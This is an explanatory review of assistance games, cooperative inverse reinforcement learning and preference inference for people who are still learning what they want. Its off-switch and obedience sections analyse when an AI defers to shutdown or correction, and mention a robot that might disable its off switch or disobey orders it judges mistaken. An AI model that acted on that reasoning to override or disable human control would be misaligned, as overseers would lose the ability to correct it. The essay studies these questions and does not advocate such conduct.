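# Assistance games and value learning with people who are still learning what they want

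## Assistance games and the person who knows what she wants

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant working towards the same goal, which only the person knows at the start. Both receive the same reward, but the assistant has to work out what she values from what she does. Researchers in robotics and AI safety use the model to study how a machine could serve someone's wishes without anyone first writing them down. The standard version assumes that the person knows her own wishes.

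People often don't yet know what they want. Suppose a woman has a new desk and a robot that tidies it every night. On Monday she puts the screen by the window to try it out, and she leaves it there on Tuesday and Wednesday because one day is too short a trial. The robot treats each day's placement as her preference, so when she moves the screen to the wall on Thursday, it puts the screen back. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) use a similar desk example in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. They point out that a robot that assumes she is already choosing well will infer the wrong preferences, while a robot that allows for her learning has a better chance of getting them right and could even show her a layout she would never have tried.

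### The game, step by step

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave the definition that later papers build on, and they called the game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. It has a set of world states s (where everything on the desk is), a set of actions for the person and another for the robot, and a rule that fixes the chance of each next state given the present state and both actions. A reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) assigns a number to each state and pair of actions. The reward parameter θ stands for whatever determines how good an outcome is for the person. The game also has a prior probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

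1. Chance draws a starting state and a value of θ from the prior. The person sees θ. The robot does not, though it knows the prior.
2. Both players observe the current state and choose their actions.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and each sees what the other did.
4. The world moves to its next state, and the players go back to step 2. The value of θ stays as it was.

After each of her actions, the robot updates its probabilities for the possible values of θ. Because the person and the robot share the reward, she teaches and it learns when doing so increases that reward, although the rules require neither.

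Before the idea had its name, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues described, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, an assistant that watches someone pursue a goal and picks actions to lower the overall cost. The goal is the hidden part of the state. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) introduced the term "hidden-goal MDP" for such problems (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of choosing a sequence of actions in a partly random world). Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) then developed the model at length in a journal article with the same title as the first paper. In that model, the user picks a goal from a finite list at the start of each episode, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and the goal stays the same until the episode ends. The assistant sees everything she does. One of their test systems predicted which folder a computer user was heading for and offered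 shortcuts.

In that model, the user's way of acting is a part of the environment that the assistant has to estimate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made her a player, who can consider what the robot will learn from her actions when she chooses them.

### Why leave the objective open

The obvious alternative is to write down an objective and have the machine pursue it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin with Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want, and with King Midas, whose wish was granted exactly as he stated it. They also give the more modest example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, whose best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

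Inverse reinforcement learning instead has the robot watch people and infer their reward function from their behaviour. If the robot adopts that function as its own, then after watching people get coffee in the morning, it will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective to maximise the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. A harder problem is that inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as an expert doing her own task as if the robot were not there, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it.

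Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example about office supplies to show what difference teaching makes. A woman makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would then infer that she wants staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. So she gives up 0.02 and makes one of each. In the equilibrium the paper computes, she does this for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92. The lower limit is where two staples followed by 90 more, worth 92(1 − θ), are worth exactly 51, the value of an even mix from both players.

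All of this depends on her knowing θ fairly precisely. At θ = 0.3 the right lesson is two staples, and a person who could not tell 0.3 from 0.49 would not know which lesson to give.

The mathematics also depends on the person knowing what she wants. Games in which several players each hold private information are extremely hard to solve. Here the only private information is θ, which the person sees once, at the start, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the game to a problem for a single decision maker who cannot see part of the state (a partially observable MDP, or POMDP). They show that some best pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that "the human is a full information agent" to cut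 the complexity by another exponential factor. Their method also works without assuming that she acts rationally, but it still assumes that she knows θ. These assumptions are separate, since a person may know exactly what she wants and go about it badly, or act sensibly on a mistaken idea of what she wants. If she is still learning, she has beliefs of her own that change with experience and that the robot cannot see, so the robot's belief about θ alone no longer sums up the situation.

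### From choices to wishes

To learn from her actions the robot needs some account of how wishes produce actions. The usual one allows for mistakes and makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, state it in a form equivalent to this:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ)), where the sum is over all actions a′ available to her.

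Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. β measures how reliably she picks what is best for her. As β approaches 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she chooses only among the best actions. People who choose by this rule are called "Boltzmann-rational" or "noisily optimal". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace the rule's use in inverse reinforcement learning to papers by Ramachandran and Amir in 2007 and by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008.

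Now apply the rule to the desk. Let the robot consider two hypotheses, that she likes the screen by the window and that she likes it by the wall, and give each a probability of one half. The layout she likes is worth 1 to her, the other 0, and β is 2. If she likes the window, she puts the screen there with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. If she likes the wall, she puts it by the window with probability 0.12. On Monday the robot sees the screen by the window, and Bayes' rule gives

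P(likes window | screen by window) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88.

Each further day by the window multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4, so by Wednesday evening the robot's probability for the window is 99.75 per cent. On Thursday she gets tired of the glare and moves the screen to the wall for good. The robot divides the odds by 7.4 once, which lowers its probability for the window to 98 per cent.

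The arithmetic is correct, but the likelihoods of 0.88 and 0.12 are wrong because they describe someone who knows which layout suits her. If she had no idea on Monday, she was equally likely to start by the window under either hypothesis, and the robot's probability should have stayed at one half that day. Her move on Thursday was probably the most informative thing she did all week, because it came after three days' experience.

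### Learning by trying

The simplest model of a person in this position is the bandit, named after slot machines. A player chooses among N options, or "arms". Each arm gives a random reward with its own average, which she isn't told. In each round she pulls one arm and sees its reward. She can exploit, by choosing the arm that has done best so far, or explore, by trying one she knows less about, but she can't do both in the same round.

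Regret measures how much reward she loses, on average, by not always pulling the best arm. Chan and colleagues define the regret after t rounds as the sum over all arms k of (μ* − μₖ) × Tₖ(t), where μ* is the average reward of the best arm, μₖ is that of arm k, and Tₖ(t) is the number of times she has pulled arm k. Suppose a standing desk, her best option, gives her a comfortable day 80 per cent of the time and a seat by the window 60 per cent of the time. Ten days by the window then add 10 × 0.2 = 2 comfortable days to her regret, however many of those ten days were actually comfortable.

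For any strategy, there are bandit problems on which expected regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of time. Some strategies achieve that rate, including upper confidence bound (UCB) methods, which favour whichever arm could still plausibly turn out best. Consistency is a weaker standard that requires only that average regret per round fall to zero in the long run. A strategy can meet it by trying every arm forever, but less and less often, and choosing the best-looking arm the rest of the time.

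A purely greedy learner, who always picks the option with the best average so far, does not meet even this standard. If she tries each desk once, there is a 12 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.2) that the day by the window goes well and the day standing goes badly. The standing desk then has an average of zero, and the window's average can never fall that low, so she sits by the window for the rest of her working life and loses, on average, a fifth of a comfortable day every day. An observer would think she firmly prefers the window. A common fix is the ε-greedy rule, under which she picks at random in a small fraction ε of rounds. Under win-stay-lose-shift, an even cruder rule, she repeats a choice after a good result and switches after a bad one. This keeps her from getting stuck, but she never settles on a desk, and her regret grows in proportion to time.

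### Discovery, construction and change

In a bandit problem, θ is the set of average rewards, which exists from the start and which the player learns by playing. This is preference discovery. For example, a man who has never eaten aubergine orders it and learns that he dislikes it. He would have disliked it last year too, so only his belief about θ has changed. We can therefore ask how far that belief was from the truth and how easily he could have corrected it.

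It is less clear what the truth would be when a kitchen fitter asks a customer what colour of grout she wants. She has never thought about grout. After looking at six samples she sincerely wants the pale grey, but with six other samples in another order she might have wanted something else. Asking her helps to form the preference (preference construction), and beforehand there was perhaps no θ for an assistant to be uncertain about. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a related objection to assistance games in general, that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. The argument draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be weighed on a common scale. The grout example doesn't require so strong a claim, because the customer does end up with a ranking, which somebody torn between incommensurable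 values may never do. But the objection applies in both cases, because step 1 of the game draws a θ that neither person has.

Preferences can also change. A woman who loved loud parties at twenty wants to be in bed by ten at thirty-five. She may have known exactly what she wanted at both ages, but θ changed. An assistant then needs to know whether today's θ or next year's counts. If its actions can change θ, it may get more reward by shifting her towards wishes that are easy to satisfy, which is the source of what the literature calls influence incentives.

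The three are easier to define than to tell apart. Someone gives up sugar in her coffee and a month later prefers it without. She may have discovered what she always liked, or her taste may have changed. She would order the same coffee either way, so an assistant that sees only her choices has to assume which one happened. Chan and colleagues motivate their work with preferences that change with experience and time, but their formal model holds θ constant, which makes it a model of discovery.

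### The assumption in recent work

For years assistance games remained toy problems, set in small grid worlds with around ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) extended them to a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In this game, a person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. The goal, θ, is the target house, which the person sees but the assistant does not. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns one point, and each wrong one loses a point.

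The best variant of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, built only about 7 per cent of the goal house, apparently because it had to learn to guess the goal and to act on the guess at the same time, from a very noisy reward. AssistanceZero separates these tasks. A neural network predicts the goal and the person's next actions, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses the predictions to plan. With a simulated builder, the assistant built 27 per cent of the house, and the builder's own actions fell from 200 to 158. Laidlaw and colleagues then had 16 people build houses alone, with this assistant, with one trained to imitate an expert helper, and with the human expert. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitator 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than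 alone.

In the same project, Laidlaw and colleagues tested the Boltzmann rule on people who did know θ, by comparing several models of the human builder with records of real builders. A model trained to approximate Boltzmann rationality predicted people's actions far worse than models trained on human play, and it finished 79 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent. The test involved long sequences of moves in a fiddly game, and the rule may do better on single choices, but the result is a reason to be wary of relying on the rule even for people who know what they want.

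The experimenters supplied that knowledge by showing participants the goal house as a translucent blueprint laid over the game. The houses came from an earlier data set, for which people had been free to build any house they liked. Those builders may well have decided on the roof while they were building the walls, but the new game used only their finished houses, each as a fixed θ. Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how one might train chat assistants this way, with a simulated user who receives a written description of the task and so would also know from the first message what she wanted.

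Lazarski and Fernández Fisac likewise assume that the objective is "known to the human", and study how quickly a robot can learn it. In their example, the human wants one of two block structures. At a certain point, the first requires the next block to go at the side, while the second allows the side or the top. A builder who makes no mistakes and thinks only of the task chooses the side with probability 1 under the first goal and ½ under the second. A robot that gave the first goal a prior probability of b therefore raises it to 2b / (1 + b) on seeing a block at the side. If b was below one third, the result is still below one half, so when she wants the first structure, the robot completes the wrong one whatever she does. They propose that the robot assume she chooses with its inference in mind, so that a block at the side unambiguously signals the first goal. They prove that, for a class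 of games, this lets the robot identify her goal in a single step, but it can only help someone who has a goal to signal.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general guarantees so far. In each of the game's T rounds, the person sees her current preference θ⁽ᵗ⁾ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both then see the reward. The tidying robot would have less information, since it never learns how comfortable she was. The person and the assistant start without a shared code and must develop one as they play. "Assistance regret" is how far their reward falls short of a fraction, 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent), of what the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight would have earned. If the person has k possible actions, the assistant can have at most k different responses. The fraction is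 needed because choosing the k responses that together serve the most preferences includes a well-known covering problem as a special case, and no efficient algorithm for that problem can guarantee more than this fraction of the best result unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

Over T rounds, their algorithms keep regret against this benchmark on the order of T^(3/4), or √T if the two players agree on a code beforehand. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average shortfall over 10,000 rounds is about 0.1 per round, or 0.01 with a code.

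The model lets the person's preferences change from round to round, but nature must fix the sequence before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails if nature may choose each new preference in response to what the players have done. With three possible preferences and two actions for the person, regret can then reach at least T/6, a constant average loss per round. The proof assumes an adversary who picks the worst preference for the players each time. A real person whose tastes shift under her assistant's influence isn't trying to defeat it, but no guarantee of this kind covers her at present. Both versions also assume that the person sees θ⁽ᵗ⁾ before she acts, so neither covers the woman at the desk, who has no θ to observe on Monday morning.

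## The off-switch game when the person is unsure of her own interests

An assistant that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let her stop it, because her objection is evidence about its own goal. This is the main safety argument for assistance games, and *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) states it mathematically. The paper responds to the worry that a machine with a fixed objective will disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off.

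The game lasts one round. A robot has an action in mind, and the action is worth U to the person. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

1. It acts at once, which gives both players U.
2. It switches itself off, which gives both players 0.
3. It tells her its plan and waits. She then lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

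If she knows U and chooses sensibly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore always yields the larger of U and 0, and on average this can't be worse than committing to either option in advance:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This holds even if the robot is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, because she would veto it only in the 1 per cent of cases where it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to a theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers a decision's expected value.

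Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for its user. Her payoff is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, she approves with probability 0.6 and then gains 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, the assistant is more confident that she will benefit. It still asks, but asking is worth only 0.5 more than booking at once (40.5 versus 40).

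### How reliable she has to be

The argument depends on the link between her choice and U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would give a mixture of U and 0, which is never better than the better of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a person who chooses by the noisily optimal rule and so errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over its best alternative is

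Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and a correction is a decision of hers that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow U. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random. The paper's example of someone whose decisions hardly follow U is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have an off switch within reach.

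An adult with no experience of the options can be in the same position. If she has no idea whether an action would suit her, π is flat, the first term is zero, and the robot never gains by waiting. Her mistakes can also be about important choices, since people often have the least experience with the choices that matter most.

Suppose that the robot that tidies a woman's desk can replace it with a standing desk. She has never worked standing up. The change is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and whichever is true, she judges it correctly with probability q. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, she allows a good change with probability q and a bad one with probability 1 − q, so waiting is worth

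0.6 × q × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 10 = 10q − 4.

| Chance that she judges correctly (q) | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Robot's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2 | 1.5 | act |
| 0.60 | 2 | 2 | either |
| 0.90 | 2 | 5 | wait |
| 1.00 | 2 | 6 | wait |

The robot defers only if q is above 0.6, because it would be right 60 per cent of the time just by guessing that she will like the desk. Unequal stakes move the threshold. If the loss from a bad desk were only 5, acting would be worth 4 and waiting 8q − 2, so q would have to exceed 0.75.

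Other papers reduce the game to similar terms. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses one probability that the person prefers the action and another that she acts rationally. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon object that the 2017 analysis counterintuitively treats an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility. But when there are only two options, choosing the wrong one always means choosing the one with lower utility. A woman who has never used a standing desk can do that by mistake, without wanting to harm herself.

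When the assistant is already confident that it should book, even a small chance of a wrong answer can make asking worse than booking at once. Neth considers an assistant that sometimes mishears "yes" as "no" and the reverse, and a user who is sometimes wrong about herself has the same effect on the payoffs. Let e be the chance of a wrong answer, and suppose it is the same whatever the hotel is worth to her. In the first hotel example, asking is worth 18 − 26e, which beats booking at once as long as e is below about 31 per cent. In the second, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, which beats booking at once only if e is below about 1.2 per cent. Deference can also fail because of how the assistant reasons. Neth points out that an agent may have reason to refuse free information if it gives extra weight to the worst case or isn't certain that it will update its beliefs correctly.

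### What a trial is worth

Suppose the woman borrows a standing desk for a fortnight, which raises q from 0.55 to 0.9. Without the trial, the robot would replace the desk without asking, for an expected value of 2. After it, the robot would wait for her decision, for an expected value of 5. The trial is therefore worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than 3. If she already judged correctly 80 per cent of the time, waiting would be worth 4 without a trial, and raising q to 0.9 would add only 1.

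This works because she learns something that the robot doesn't. If the robot could judge the result as accurately as she can, say from how long she stands each day, it could make the decision itself and also expect 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their model, which assumes that the robot can learn about U only from her decision about the switch. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide.

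### When neither player sees θ

The threshold of 0.6 assumes that she follows her own impression and ignores everything else. Suppose instead that she knows, as the robot does, that 60 per cent of people like her take to standing desks. With q at 0.55, an unfavourable impression should lower her probability that the desk suits her only to 0.27/0.49, or about 55 per cent, so she should still let the robot go ahead. She then approves whatever her impression is, and waiting is worth 2, the same as acting. So her ignorance doesn't by itself give the robot a reason to overrule her. The reason came from her trusting a weak impression over better evidence. (The trial is still worth 3.)

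Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, prove a general version of this. In their model, the person and the assistant share one payoff, but each may see only some of the relevant facts. If there are finitely many possible states and observations, some pair of strategies gives the highest expected payoff, even if nobody knows θ. If the assistant's observations add nothing to hers, some optimal pair has the assistant always defer, and if hers add nothing to the assistant's, it never needs to defer.

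The formalism therefore still applies when she doesn't know θ, but the robot learns less from her choices. In the original game, her permission proves that U isn't negative. In the desk example, if she follows her impression and q is 0.9, a "yes" raises the robot's probability that the desk suits her from 60 to 93 per cent. If q is 0.55, the probability rises to only 65 per cent. If she sensibly approves whatever her impression is, the robot learns nothing from a "yes".

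Deferring can also lead to a worse result, even if she reasons perfectly, when each player knows something the other doesn't. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be old or new, and only she knows which. The code for the job is equally likely to fit the old system or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Code that fits has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, with a payoff of −5, and old code fails harmlessly on the new system, with a payoff of −1. If the assistant always asks before running the code, her best reply is to say yes only if her system is new, and the average payoff is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75.

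Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer if it can tell her everything it has observed, since she can then make the whole decision. Better information never lowers the best joint payoff in their model, but it can reduce deference if she still lacks some of what the assistant knows. For example, in a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting her see the full version number instead of only the first digit raises the best average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant then asks less often. The desk trial increases deference because the robot has no private information about the desk.

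### Not knowing and changing one's mind

This all assumes that the value of the desk is fixed before she tries it. The original argument still applies to a person who doesn't know θ if she replaces U with its expected value given her evidence. Waiting is then never worse if she weighs the evidence properly, the assistant knows nothing relevant that she doesn't, and asking has no downside of its own. If she says yes in the first week and no in the third, the later answer is better evidence about the same θ.

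The argument doesn't carry over to someone whose θ changes. The theorem about free information assumes that learning doesn't change a person's utility function, and Neth sets aside cases in which the assistant's proposal alters her preferences. Suppose the fortnight gets the woman used to standing without teaching her anything, so that the chance of the desk suiting her rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Replacing the desk is now worth 8 by her new tastes, so the trial has gained 6, twice as much as the trial that informed her. It is still worth 2 by her original tastes, in which case the trial has gained nothing. The off-switch theorems can't settle which figure should count, because they take U as given.

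A person may also have no preference between two options yet. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove that someone forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the robot. She may pick at random, and so choose differently when asked again. The robot then has less reason to defer to her, although she has made no mistake. They conclude that an assistant should allow for incomplete preferences, so that "I can't compare these" counts as an answer.

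Their earlier paper deals with a person who has a complete ranking but can't tell close options apart. They show that a robot will then stay under her control only if it represents its own uncertainty about her utility, which rules out systems that predict a single value. In their running example, the robot proposes a new risotto recipe to replace the best one she knows. The model assumes her errors have the same spread for both recipes, though she has cooked one before and may never have tasted the other. If she were still learning what she likes, her errors would be larger for the new recipe and would shrink after she first tasted it.

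### Obeying someone who gives poor orders

The off-switch game has one decision, but in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a long series of them. At each step, the person orders an action, and the robot decides whether to follow the order. She knows θ, which stays fixed, but she chooses noisily. A blindly obedient robot does whatever she orders, while the alternative robot estimates θ from all her orders so far and does what is best according to that estimate.

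Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot is blindly obedient if and only if the person never makes a mistake. If she does make mistakes, the robot can do better by estimating θ from many noisy orders, but it gains only if it disobeys some of them. The more often she errs, the more the robot eventually gains, although it also learns more slowly. In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

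This depends on her errors scattering around what she really wants. If she wrongly believes that standing all day would exhaust her, her orders all err in the same direction, and more of them will make the robot surer of her mistaken belief. Milli and colleagues show that a robot using the maximum likelihood estimate, the θ that makes her orders most probable, takes the same actions whatever level of noise it assumes, because a wrong noise level rescales the estimate without changing which action ranks first. This result fails if her judgement improves with experience, since no single noise level then fits both her early and her late orders.

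They also examine a robot with the wrong list of features, the aspects of an outcome that she might care about. A robot that lacks some of the right features obeys too little and can do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeys more, and still does better than a blindly obedient one. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few, and propose a test for missing ones. The robot obeys blindly for an initial period, ten orders in their simulations, and checks how often its estimate of what she wants, based on a single order, would have led it to carry out that order. If it wouldn't have done so nearly every time, it probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. The test wouldn't detect the woman's mistake about standing, because someone who really disliked standing would give the same orders.

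### Control without a settled goal

In AI safety, a "corrigible" system is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a robot corrigible if it lets a person convey and achieve any goal, regardless of the robot's initial beliefs. Their one-step result holds only if every goal has its own signal, signalling doesn't hurt her performance on the task, and she knows her goal and almost never makes a mistake.

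Their block-building example shows what happens without that knowledge. Two blocks remain, and the two possible structures differ in only one of them. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so the right structure earns 2 and the wrong one 0. If the prior probability that she wants the first structure is 0.2, a robot that reads her moves literally always completes the second and earns 1.6 on average. The robot that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose builds whichever structure she signals. If she is right about which one she wants with probability q, it earns 2q on average, so it does better only if q is above 0.8. As in the standing desk example, she has to be right more often than the robot would be if it relied on its prior.

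She has full control of this robot at any value of q, but she may still not end up with the structure that suits her. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) states the general result that corrigibility and net benefit to the person are logically independent.

Designers could still require the robot to ask and wait for her answer. With the standing desk and q at 0.55, this rule lowers her expected reward from 2 to 1.5, but that small loss protects her against a wrong prior. If the true chance that the desk suits her is 0.5, and the robot believes it to be 0.6, acting is worth 0 and waiting 0.5. Milli and colleagues likewise advise designers to err on the side of obedience while robots' models of people remain unreliable. After the trial the rule makes no difference, because a robot that maximises her expected reward would ask her anyway.

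## Mistaking exploration for preference

In a post on what goes wrong when software infers people's values from a mistaken model of how they decide, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a woman who walks to a café that has already closed. A system that assumes she knew it was closed has to explain the trip some other way, such as by inferring that she likes walks. A model that treats people as noisily optimal allows for random slips, but her mistake came from a false belief. An observer can do better by inferring both what she believed and what she wanted.

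### Misinformed and tempted diners

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a model that makes both inferences at once. Its agent chooses by the noisily optimal rule but can go wrong in two further ways. It may have false beliefs about facts such as whether a shop is open. These beliefs are probabilities, which it updates by Bayes' rule when it sees something relevant. It may also be inconsistent over time, because a reward d steps in the future counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. If k = 1 per day, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow (worth $55 now), but $110 in 31 days ($3.44) is worth more than $100 in 30 days ($3.23). Someone who discounts like this plans to wait for the larger sum but takes the smaller one when the thirtieth day comes.

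Evans and colleagues place such agents on a small grid of streets with two doughnut shops, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. Each place has one utility on arrival and another a step later, which makes temptation possible. Alice sets off by the shortest route to the vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −7 a step later, while the café is worth 4 and then 6. The doughnut shop is three steps from Alice's home and the café is five. With k = 1 per step, the doughnut is worth 10/4 − 7/5 = 1.1 to her as she leaves home and the café is worth 4/6 + 6/7 = 1.5, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the values are 10 − 7/2 = 6.5 and 4/3 + 6/4 = 2.8, so she goes in. Alice is "naive", meaning she doesn't foresee this change. Beth has similar tastes but is "sophisticated",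 so she foresees it and avoids the doughnut shop.

To infer preferences, Evans and colleagues run the model backwards. They consider many possible agents, each with its own utilities U, beliefs b, type Y (naive, sophisticated or without discounting), impatience k and reliability β. Bayes' rule then gives each combination a probability:

P(U, b, Y, k, β | actions) ∝ P(actions | U, b, Y, k, β) × P(U, b, Y, k, β).

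The observer has to infer preferences and beliefs together, because a walk may be evidence of a preference only if the walker held a certain belief. Suppose Beth's long route leads past the noodle shop, which is closed today. The observer starts with even odds that she likes noodles best and, independently, even odds that she thinks the shop is open. She takes this route with probability 0.9 if both are true and 0.1 otherwise. Seeing her take it raises the probability that both are true from 0.25 to 0.75, and the probability that she likes noodles best from 0.5 to 0.83. If the observer instead assumes she knew the shop was closed, the probability that she likes noodles best stays at 0.5.

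The same problem affects feedback to robots. Gong and Zhang (2020) point out in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* that a person who misunderstands how a robot's actions work may give feedback that misleads it about what she wants.

### The model and human judges

Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with those of people who saw the same walks. In one experiment, they told 120 people that the agent knew the town and showed them two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the vegetarian café. The participants then rated four explanations of a new walk. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's.

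In another experiment, 31 people wrote their own explanations of Alice's walk and 40 wrote explanations of Beth's, without being told what the agent knew. For each walk, the model and the participants agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation, which fits these walks only for a narrow range of utilities.

In the last experiment, 50 participants saw the agent choose a doughnut shop twice and the vegetarian café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the participants judged that it did. A model without discounting infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the trip to the café as noise.

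This is modest support for the model. The margin of error on the human figure was 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly divided. The agent was fictional, so the experiment could test only whether the model's inferences match people's, and people may be wrong. Evans and colleagues say that future work needs a standard other than human judgement.

The false beliefs in these experiments are about the town, but Alice knows exactly how much she likes doughnuts. Someone who is still learning her tastes is uncertain about U itself, and the observer can't see what she learns on each visit.

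### Five visits to two cafés

Suppose a woman has moved to a new neighbourhood and picks cafés by win-stay-lose-shift. In Chan and colleagues' version, each visit either succeeds or fails, and after a failure she picks one of the other cafés uniformly at random.

Over five days, an assistant sees her go to cafés A, B, A, B and A. If it assumes that she is noisily optimal, it treats each visit as independent evidence of her preference. She chose A three times out of five, so with β = 2 the best-fitting gap in value is ln(3/2)/2, or about 0.2, and the assistant concludes that she slightly prefers A. If a third café, C, was open all week, the assistant also takes her five visits elsewhere as evidence against C.

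But a person who follows win-stay-lose-shift leaves a café only after a bad visit. She left A after the first and third days and B after the second and fourth, so she has had two bad visits to each. Her sixth choice will show how the fifth visit went. If every success rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start, the expected rate after s good visits and f bad ones is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). This gives 1/4 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/2 for C, which she has never tried, so the assistant should suggest C.

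### Why more visits don't correct the error

If her choices were noisily optimal, more data would help. A random slip doesn't depend on what happened the day before, so over many visits the slips cancel out and she visits the best café most. But a learner's mistakes depend on her earlier results. Chan and colleagues call them "stateful and self-reinforcing", and their experiments measure what an assistant loses by ignoring this. For example, the greedy learner had one bad day at a standing desk and never went back, so each further day by the window strengthens the wrong conclusion.

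With win-stay-lose-shift, the extra data can be uninformative for a different reason. Suppose there are only two cafés, and she enjoys 30 per cent of her visits to A and 20 per cent of her visits to B. In the long run she leaves A as often as she leaves B, so A's share of her visits times 0.7 equals B's share times 0.8, and A gets 53 per cent. If a neighbour enjoys 93 per cent of her visits to A and 92 per cent of her visits to B, she leaves A after 7 per cent of visits and B after 8 per cent. The ratio is the same, so A again gets 53 per cent.

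An assistant that only counts visits can't tell these two women apart, even after ten thousand visits. Yet if a third café opens, the first woman should try it, while her neighbour has little reason to. The order of their visits distinguishes them, since the first woman switches cafés on about 75 per cent of days and her neighbour on about 7.5 per cent. The noisily optimal rule treats each visit as independent of the last, so an assistant that relies on it ignores the order.

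More data can also make an observer confident of something false. Steinhardt and Evans inferred the preferences of a woman who has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last possible day. After six days of waiting, a noisily optimal model makes it very likely that she doesn't care about the task. When she does it, the estimate returns to roughly where it started, because the model now attributes the whole sequence to noise. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

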